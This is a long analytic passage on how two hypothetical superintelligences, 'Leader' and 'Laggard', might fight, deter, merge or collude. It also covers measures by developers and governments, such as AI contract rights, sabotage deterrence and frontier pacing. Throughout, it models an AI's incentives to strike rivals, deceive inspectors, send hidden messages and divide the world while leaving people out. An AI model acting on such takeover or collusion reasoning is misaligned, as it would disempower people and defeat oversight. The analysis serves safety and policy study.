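The best-known theoretical result, from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the paper's version, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. If both submit a program that cooperates when the two texts are identical and defects otherwise, both cooperate. A player who submitted anything different would face defection and get at most the payoff for mutual defection, so neither has a reason to change.

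Tennenholtz proves that programs like this can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself against opponents trying to minimize its payoff. Leader and Laggard could therefore keep to a split of 0.84 and 0.16, since a program could punish any departure from it. They could also keep to 0.81 and 0.19, and the theorem doesn't determine which split they would choose.

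A test for identical text is fragile, because one extra space would make two programs that behave in exactly the same way defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the test with a mathematical proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program of this kind that cooperates only if it finds a proof, below a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the limit on length is high enough, two copies of the program find the proofs and cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will act. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The program never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

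A small change in the program can reverse the result. Consider a trusting program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when it meets this suspicious program, the trusting one cooperates and the suspicious one defects. Their symmetry theorem also implies that two copies of the trusting program defect against each other if the limit is high enough. Two systems can therefore be readable and look friendly but still fail to cooperate, and the outcome may depend on what each does when it can't prove anything.

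### What this requires of a neural network

All these results assume that each side sees the program that will actually act, and that the program is simple enough to analyse. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) calls formally checking an opponent's arbitrary program "hopeless in practice". In a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

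Glass tried something closer to how people judge one another. Nine strategies, written in plain English, took turns as the decider. Each time, a language model read both the decider's strategy and the other player's, then applied the decider's to choose whether to share a sum of money equally or take all of it. The winning strategy shared only with those that would share with it. A strategy that always shared came eighth, and one that always took everything came last.

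However, the payoffs favoured this result. Because each extra dollar was worth less than the one before, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. Leader may value extra chips almost equally however many it has, so it would lose much more by sharing than the players did. The model also followed the strategies it was given, so a player could not state a generous strategy and then take the money.

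*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models can already write programs that analyse and adapt to an opponent's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' strategies, to avoid the practical difficulties of program equilibrium. In both cases the models read a strategy written down for the purpose, whereas Leader's real strategy would be spread over billions of numbers. Two exact copies of one network could confirm that they were identical, but Leader and Laggard come from different companies and have different goals.

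Partial access may still help. Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments in which programs learned something about their opponents without seeing their full code, and greater transparency led to more cooperation.

Laggard is the one that needs to bind itself, because it will grow stronger. Leader is more capable than Laggard until month 18, so it might be able to inspect Laggard's network and understand it when no human could. But Laggard would have to open itself to the system most likely to attack it, and what Leader learned might help it attack. Laggard might also show Leader a harmless version of itself and keep a different one on a disconnected computer.

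Laggard is still in takeoff during those months, too. Leader could verify at month 12 that Laggard wanted to keep the agreement, but more training could change what Laggard wanted by month 18. Laggard's developer or government could also order changes to the training. A binding promise would therefore need their cooperation as well as Laggard's, unless Laggard were out of their control.

Better ways to make commitments could also cause conflict. DiGiovanni describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who can commit to demands before they bargain. If Alice commits to demanding 50% of a resource and Bob commits to demanding 70%, no deal is possible. Similarly, Leader might commit never to accept less than 0.87 while Laggard commits never to concede more than 0.81. These demands lead to war even though each is reasonable by itself.

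Conditional commitments could prevent some of these clashes, for instance if both systems agreed in advance to renegotiate incompatible demands. But each has a reason to commit before the other does, and to avoid learning about the other's commitments so that they can't influence its own. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that such agents will reach an equilibrium, so Tennenholtz's result shows only that stable agreements exist, not that two superintelligences would find one.

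### Merging into one system

Leader and Laggard could avoid the need for promises by merging, an option suggested by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about cooperation between AIs. They would jointly build a new system that pursued a compromise between their goals, then give it everything they controlled. Laggard couldn't break the deal at month 18 because Laggard would no longer exist.

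The compromise would need careful wording. Suppose the successor valued theorems at 0.84 and materials at 0.16, and each chip was equally productive in either use. Every chip would be worth more to it proving theorems than designing materials, so it would use them all for theorems and Laggard would get nothing. To give Laggard its share, the two systems would have to build a fixed division of the chips into the successor's goal, or draw lots with odds of 84 to 16.

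They would also have to know how to give a system exactly the goal they intended. Nobody can do this with neural networks today, and if Salib is right, an AI of about human ability couldn't do it either. Leader and Laggard might learn how, but each would still have to watch the construction closely enough to rule out tampering, and make sure that the other hadn't kept back a copy of itself or some of its chips. Either one could prove that it had handed over a computer more easily than it could prove that it had no others.

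A merger is most plausible late, between mature systems that understand networks like their own. But the leader has to decide between month 12 and month 18, when the commitment problem is worst and a merger, the best solution to it, is probably not yet available.

### Deals that leave people out

A deal between Leader and Laggard could be good for both and still be bad for people, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an article on their book's website, compares people who play AIs off against each other to a few children who officially govern a city of feuding sociopaths. The children can reward informers from a treasure chest, but only until the sociopaths can take it.

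The article adds that the AIs would have the strongest reason to work together when people were about to gain lasting control over them. If people were close to building a superintelligence that shared human goals, every other AI would soon lose its last chance at most of the universe's resources. The article also points out that models trained separately can already send each other hidden messages.

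Current systems sometimes help one another even to their own detriment. According to Duclaux and colleagues, some of the agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident ended their own runs to get information for others, though those agents weren't rivals.

Others have compared the situation to European colonialism. The European powers often fought one another, but they divided most of Africa among themselves without a general war. An African kingdom that trusted the European balance of power to protect it would have been badly mistaken, because the treaties that restrained those powers mainly covered how they treated one another.

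One objection is that two AIs with unrelated goals have no more reason to side with each other than with people. Laggard might prefer to ally with humanity against Leader, much as democracies and the Soviet Union fought together against Germany. This is fair while people have something to offer, and at month 12 they still run the power stations and chip factories. The usual reply is that an alliance needs trust, and AIs that could inspect each other might have grounds for trust that people, who can't inspect either one, would lack.

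A deal would not end the motive to prevent rivals, either. If Leader had a share of 0.84 and Laggard 0.16, a third superintelligence could reduce both shares. The two systems would both have reason to stop people from building it, and they could split the effort. A deal would therefore solve Leader's problem with Laggard, but whether it would solve people's problem with Leader depends on what the two systems do about the next project.

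### Deterrence among many systems

Several superintelligences might also keep one another in check without any agreement. The investor Albert Wenger argued this in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), on his blog Continuations. He thinks the world avoided nuclear war because the secrets of the bomb leaked to the Soviet Union early, after which neither side could attack without being destroyed. A superintelligence that tried to dominate the world might similarly expect others to attack it.

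The title refers to science fiction novels in which civilizations stay hidden because more advanced ones could destroy any they notice. Wenger suggests that a superintelligence in a world with many others might "stay dark" in the same way. It would gather enough resources to work on its goal but not enough to attract attention. He admits that a group of such systems might act together against humanity.

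Deterrence works only if the victim or its allies can hit back. They may be able to once several systems have finished their takeoffs and placed copies in many locations. At month 12, Leader faces no system that can act on a world scale, so Wenger's argument gives it little reason to hold back. The argument even adds to the case for an early attack, since Leader might never again be able to attack without fear of retaliation.

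However, Leader can't be sure it is alone. A secret government system might have finished its takeoff earlier and kept quiet, for the reason Wenger gives. Even a small chance of this could deter a Leader that expected to do well without attacking. But if every system stays hidden because discovery means destruction, the arrangement isn't very safe. A system that finds another has the same reason to shoot first as Fearon's gunslingers.

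### Bargaining with people

Leader might have to bargain with humanity first, since people built Laggard and could build others. Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems. In principle, both sides would again do better with a deal than a war.

Goldstein is nevertheless pessimistic, because he thinks the usual obstacles to peace would be especially large. People can't work out an AI's chance of winning a war from the tests they use to measure it, and they have no earlier war between people and AIs to learn from. Many people might also refuse to believe that an AI could win, or that they could bargain with it.

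Changes in power also make a deal harder. AI systems keep improving, sometimes suddenly, so people can't rely on a bargain that an AI accepts while it is weak. A compromise may itself change the balance of power. If an AI agreed to let people install an off switch, it would lose much of its power to enforce the rest of the agreement. If people let it improve itself a little, it would be better able to demand more.

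Goldstein also doubts the two sides could keep a war limited. Human enemies often spare each other's cities, and each side knows it could lose its own if it attacks the other's. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. He suggests people could give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so both sides would have a border to respect.

His analysis covers AIs with roughly human-level power, so it only partly applies to Leader at month 12. Leader may be far more intelligent than any person, but it needs people's work, which gives them considerable bargaining power.

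In Leader's case, the balance could also shift in either direction. People have reason to fear that Leader's robots will soon replace them, and Leader has reason to fear that people will soon have Laggard on their side. Each side may therefore see itself as the declining power and see a reason to act early.

### Paying people not to build

Leader could also use what Fearon calls side payments, and pay people not to build a second superintelligence. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Leader could offer medicines, cheap energy or money. Many people would want to stop building such systems anyway, so they might not ask for much.

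Suppose that a second superintelligence would leave Leader with 0.7 instead of 1, and that payments worth 0.01 would lower the chance of a second being built from 95% to 50%. Leader would gain 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 on average, more than thirteen times what it paid. Even payments that often failed could be worth making, and they would be much less dangerous than a war.

But Leader would have to make the deal with many groups. If a hundred groups could build a superintelligence and each had a 99% chance of keeping its promise for a year, the chance that all of them would keep it is only 37%. Payments would also reward whoever seemed most likely to build one, so new groups might start projects to be paid to stop. Leader would probably have to pay governments instead of individual companies, and also monitor the chip supply.

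People would also doubt Leader's promise. Once its robots could do all the work, Leader could stop paying and rely on force. Like Laggard, it can't bind itself to keep its word. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights that would make their contracts enforceable. Courts might then help, but they have little power over a system that no longer needs anything from the society around it. People could ask for benefits that Leader couldn't take back, such as published cures, though these wouldn't protect them later.

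A payment is therefore most useful as a temporary measure that could keep other projects from starting while Leader still depended on people. Both sides would gain during that period, and neither would have to trust the other for very long.

### Restraint because someone may be watching

Leader might also hold back in the hope of a reward from beings it has never met. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggested that people who survive elsewhere could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won a conflict with humanity, then give resources to the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that had really won couldn't be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might spare people to earn the reward. Christiano thought people would give up far more than a billionth of a universe to survive, so the reward could be generous.

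Suppose that sparing people would use a billionth of Leader's future resources, and that Leader sees a one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth 1% of those resources for doing so. The expected reward is 0.000001 × 0.01, or ten billionths of its resources, which is ten times what sparing people would use.

Christiano also mentioned evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). A very large universe may contain many distant agents that reason much as Leader does. If Leader decides to be considerate towards others' values, that is evidence that those agents will decide the same, and some of them may be able to help with what Leader values. Leader can't communicate with them or cause them to do anything, so the argument works only for an agent that counts this kind of evidence as a reason to act.

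Leader could have a more ordinary reason for restraint if it might one day meet older civilizations that cared how it had behaved. Bostrom similarly suggests, in his essay on AI creation and the "cosmic host", that more powerful beings may already exist and have norms that a new superintelligence would do well to respect.

All these arguments are much stronger for sparing people than for tolerating Laggard. Leader might lose a billionth of what it has by sparing people, but 16% or more by tolerating Laggard. With the same one-in-a-million chance of a reward, the reward would have to be at least 160,000 times Leader's whole future to make up for that loss. Possible unseen observers might still affect how Leader stops Laggard. If a quiet takeover would work about as well as a war that killed millions, a slight chance of being judged would favour the takeover.

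Leader would also have trouble knowing what the observers would want. For every civilization that rewards mercy, it can imagine one that rewards something else, and it has no way to count them. Aliens might also become opponents, which would be a reason to gather resources quickly.

Soares told Christiano that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. He found it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the records to aliens, and he didn't rule out that humanity might get a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. But he counted most of these outcomes as death, and he thought they mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe. Another participant called such hopes a "Hail Mary" that hardly depends on anything people do now.

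## What could builders and governments change?

People will have made many of the choices that determine whether Leader attacks by month 12, when it can first act on a world scale. These choices include how many projects run at once, how well each company protects its computers and what goals developers try to give their systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein look for changes to the quantities in their timing model that would make the leading system less likely to attack.

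The closer contest gives a rough idea of how much each change could matter. Leader expects a lag of 120 days, an attack time of 150 days and a defence time of 60 days. It has a 75% chance of success and attacks if that chance is above 62.5%. Each row of the table changes one thing.

| Measure | What changes | Effect on Leader | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| More projects | The lag falls to 60 days | Chance of success falls to 25% | More projects are harder to stop or watch |
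| Stronger defences in advance | Defence time falls to 30 days | Chance falls to 50% | People may find the systems harder to switch off |
| Fewer resources for each system | Attack and defence each take 50% longer | Chance falls to 40% | Leader may be unable to defend itself |
| Limited goals | Peace is worth 0.92 instead of 0.7 | Leader needs a 90% chance | A short-sighted system may ignore later damage |
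| Costlier failure | A failed attack is worth 0 instead of 0.2 | Leader needs a 70% chance, so it still attacks | Threats may provoke an early attack |
| Less certainty about who is first | Leader gives even odds to being behind | Chance falls to 37% | Secrecy gets in the way of deals and inspections |

### Changing the race between attack and defence

More projects would fill the gaps between the leading ones and shorten the lag. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that this would make people safer overall. Each new project makes humanity less likely to decide never to build such systems, and makes a dangerous one harder to detect and disable. They have a similar doubt about making the systems more varied. Variety would slow an attacker, which would have to find a different weakness in each rival, but a single safety method might then not work on all of them.

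They are more confident about defences. Engineers could find and repair flaws in a system's computers before its takeoff ended, perhaps with AI that repairs software automatically. In the running example, Laggard's engineers would have to finish this work by month 14, while Laggard was still in takeoff. Leader's engineers would have an easier task, because without their help its defences would be only a month late. If they did a little over a month of the work beforehand, Leader would be safe in time and would no longer need to attack out of fear, though it might still attack for Laggard's chips.

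Limiting each system's resources can reverse the outcome. In an example from the draft, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 days and the lag is 51 days. Leader wins by one day, because 100 is less than 51 + 50 = 101. If a chip shortage makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence 75. Leader then loses by 24 days, because 150 is more than 51 + 75 = 126.

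More generally, if scarcity multiplies the attack time *A* and the defence time *D* by *s* and leaves the lag *L* alone, Leader wins if

*s*(*A* − *D*) < *L*

Scarcity therefore helps Laggard only if attacking takes longer than defending. In the running example attacking takes much less time, so the same shortage would give Leader an even stronger reason to strike first. Leader's attack would take three months instead of two, which is still quick enough. But Leader's own defences would not be ready until halfway through month 26, and Laggard could disable Leader by month 21.

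The lag might also grow, because a company short of chips may take longer to build its system. If the lag in the draft's example also grew by 50%, to 76.5 days, Leader would win again. Limits on chips would still slow AI research in general, which would give people more time to prepare.

### Changing what an attack is worth

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think influencing what the systems believe and want may be more feasible than changing the three times directly. They suggest giving a system a goal with an upper limit, or making it value later events much less than earlier ones.

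Suppose Leader would have everything to itself from month 12 to month 18 if it stayed peaceful, and 70% afterwards. If it cares equally about every month of a very long future, the first six count for almost nothing, and peace is worth 0.7 times as much as having everything forever. If it cares 20% less about each month than the one before, those six months account for about three-quarters of what it cares about. Peace is then worth 0.92, and Leader would need a 90% chance of success to attack.

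This would work well if developers could reliably give a system the goal they intended, but it's hard to see why that would be easier than repairing software.

Under the formula, penalties can deter Leader only up to a point. If failure means complete destruction, and Leader values that at 0, the threshold equals the value of peace, which is 0.7. A Leader with a 75% chance of success would still attack. A stronger threat would have to involve something worse than destruction, and there may be no such outcome for a system that only wants to prove theorems. Raising the value of peace from 0.7 to 0.85 would lift the threshold to 81%, even with failure still worth 0.2, so in this example Leader responds better to a good alternative than to any punishment.

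Uncertainty about who is first can also deter Leader from attacking, although it had little effect in the running example, where attacks are quick. The draft acknowledges that recommending uncertainty may seem odd, since political scientists often find that opponents who know each other's strength can avoid war. That knowledge helps them agree on a bargain, but the timing model assumes that no bargain is possible. If Leader and Laggard could make a deal, hiding their strength might instead cause a war.

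### Would several superintelligences be safer than one?

These measures make it more likely that several superintelligences survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think this would be safer for people, but say anyone who disagrees can reverse their recommendations.

In one thought experiment, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If many survive, about 10% of them will be, so people would have some powerful advocates. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

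The argument works only if there are many systems. With five, there is a 59% chance that none is aligned, and with only Leader and Laggard the chance is 81%. The systems must also succeed or fail independently. If every company trains its AI in much the same way, they may all be aligned or all be misaligned, and adding more would hardly improve the odds.

The comparison also changes as alignment improves. If a system has a 10% chance of being aligned, having several is better as long as they give people more than a 10% chance of a good future, which is a low threshold. If the chance is 90%, a single system would already give people a 90% chance of a good future. A world of many systems would almost certainly include some hostile ones, and the friendly majority would have to contain them nine times out of ten to do as well.

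One danger of having several superintelligences is war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could become civilian casualties of a long and pointless conflict between AIs, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They add that if such conflict is likely enough, people might be better off risking a single system. Another danger is that the systems cooperate and divide the world among themselves, as the comparison with colonial powers suggested.

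People who favour having several superintelligences often point to constitutions that set ambitious officials against one another. Officials can't gain much power without recruiting others, which gives their opponents time to notice and resist. Instead of recruiting anyone, an AI could copy itself onto more computers. The other systems would have to detect every such attempt, perhaps even underground or in space. Systems that watched one another constantly might manage this, but people would have to trust them.

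### Contracts and property for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein want the law to give AI systems a good alternative to attacking by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Their argument does not depend on whether an AI is conscious. It applies to AIs whose goals differ from people's and whose abilities are roughly human, within a wide margin either way.

Today an AI is its developer's property. The developer can delete or retrain it at any time, and the police and courts would support that decision. Salib and Goldstein think this puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. For people, that includes shutting the AI down.

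| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | 5,000 for people, 0 for the AI |
| People leave the AI alone | 0 for people, 5,000 for the AI | 3,000 each |

If an AI expects people to attack, it gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by waiting. If it expects peace, attacking is still better for it, with a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and each get 1,000, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't deter it, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

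A right not to be deleted could help keep the peace between people and an AI, but the arrangement would be fragile. Suppose the right ensures that an obedient AI gets 1,500 while people get 3,500 from its work. Both sides prefer this, since the AI would get only 1,000 from a war and people would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. But if the prize for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them less than 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone, and that would tempt it to attack. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep a promise to give up so much.

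Both sides can gain from trade. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for time on somebody's computers. In the article's example, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, and a court can punish whoever fails to deliver. Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to go to war, because the winner could abolish them, but they can enforce thousands of small sales. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

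Salib and Goldstein leave out the possibility that later gains are worth less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but if each exchange is worth a fraction *γ* of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 3/(1 − *γ*). This exceeds the 5,000 from attacking immediately only if *γ* is above 0.9994. A chance that trade will end has the same effect. If the AI has more than about a 1 in 1,667 chance, at each exchange, of no longer needing people, attacking immediately is worth more.

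Mutual attack, like peace, is a stable result of their game. An AI that expects people to attack gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should trade only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that people will do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of one in six is enough. Contract rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and they work better the more both sides expect to gain from trade.

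Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Research has found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other now have less religious conflict. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But a superintelligence might be able to do without people more easily than these groups could do without each other.

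Salib and Goldstein reply that human work may remain valuable long after AI is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour Leader can either solve 1,000 design problems or repair 10 pumps, while a person can solve one problem or repair one pump. Leader could solve 100 problems in the time it takes to repair one pump. Both would therefore gain if Leader solved 50 problems for the person in exchange for one pump repair.

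This shows that both sides can gain from trade but not that people will earn enough to live on. If Leader could build a robot for less than it takes to feed a worker, it might prefer to use the worker's land and energy itself. Critics point out that people have become rich by trading with one another, but orangutans have gained almost nothing from living beside a human economy, even though they have abilities people lack. The critics also expect a superintelligence to be good at getting people to accept bad bargains. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI powerful enough to reliably overcome humanity may not need anything from people.

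The proposal also barely addresses Laggard, because the game treats all AIs as one player. The article partly defends this by suggesting that the first such system may draw investment away from others. If that doesn't happen, a right to trade with people won't stop Leader from worrying about a second superintelligence. Leader could use its property to pay people not to build one, but it could also buy chips and prepare an attack. Rights would probably do the most good for the weaker systems that come before Leader, since those need people most and have the most to fear from being replaced.

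### Deterrence between states

Governments might also stop one another from letting any system get as far ahead as Leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) argues that major powers can deter a bid for world dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

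A state that saw a rival nearing dominance could spy on the rival's AI project and secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in this position, because none could safely ignore another's attempt to gain control. They want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

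In the running example, Laggard's government would have to act during Leader's takeoff, before month 12. If it set Leader back by six months, the lag would be gone. If its threat was convincing enough, Leader's developer might never begin the takeoff.

Threatening sabotage is harder than nuclear deterrence in one respect, because a state has to decide that a takeover is coming before it happens, while nuclear retaliation can wait until missiles land. Software leaves fewer traces than a missile base, and a developer that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its progress or spread its chips over many sites. Sabotage might also not stop a project for long, for the same reasons that Leader would find it hard to disable Laggard permanently.

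The greatest worry is that a nuclear power might strike first if it believed another country's AI would soon control the world, because it might think it had nothing to lose by going to war. This could happen even if the AI could never have taken control. If there were a 5% chance each year of a convincing false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40%.

Better communication could make such mistakes less likely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help most when both governments wanted to avoid a conflict, and less if one of them really was close to dominance and wanted to hide it.

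### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the slower pace would mean blocking models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

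Anthropic has taken some first steps alone, including its six-week training delay and its 14-day wait before using new models for research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the earlier proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the only safe choice was to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Over the six further generations of Claude he considers, the waits would total only 84 days.

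A delay too short to make AI safe can still change Leader's decision if only the leading project slows down. In the closer contest, if Leader's developer lost six weeks and Laggard's lost none, the lag would fall from 120 days to 78. Leader's chance of success would drop from 75% to 39%, and it would no longer attack. But the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A delay that short would leave Leader's chance at about 73%. If both developers waited equally long, the lag wouldn't change.

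OpenAI wants limits that every developer would share. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers would promise not to go below a certain level until people had better ways to understand and monitor AI.

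On November 30, OpenAI made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

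International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that Pachocki's plan doesn't specify how much progress in monitoring would be enough, how to measure it or who would check. Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would all have to agree. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, may also miss some of the abilities that matter most. Later training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build something dangerous.

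A shared limit would tend to shorten the lag. Suppose Leader's developer reaches the limit first and has to wait a year for better monitoring. Laggard's developer, six months behind, catches up during that year, and both may start their takeoffs at almost the same time. If the expected lag in the closer contest were zero, Leader's chance of success would be about 2%. This fits OpenAI's stated wish for many successful companies instead of a race with a single winner.

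The same pact could be dangerous if attacks are much quicker than defences, as in the running example, because a system that finished its takeoff even slightly earlier could still win. Two such systems would be like Fearon's gunslingers. A pact that brings competitors level would therefore be much safer if the competitors also used the waiting time to repair their software and secure their computers.

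Shared limits also conflict with keeping each system unsure whether it is first. Developers can't hold one another to a limit without knowing who has reached it, so OpenAI has published its perplexity figures over time, even though competitors could use them. A system that could read every company's figures would know much better whether it was first. Inspectors could keep the figures confidential, but then the public would have to trust the inspectors, and a capable system might still find out.

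A halt would go further than any limit on speed. If every project stopped permanently, Leader would have no later system to prevent. But a halt that nearly everyone observed could have the opposite effect, because one project that continued in secret might end up a year ahead instead of a few months. In the closer contest, even a lag of 180 days gives Leader a 98% chance of success.

Governments would therefore have to find hidden projects before those projects got far ahead, probably by tracking the chips. They would also have to decide whether the halt covered a superintelligence that was already running. If the halt came after month 12 and applied only to new projects, people would be blocking rivals on Leader's behalf and giving up the chance to build anything that could oppose it.
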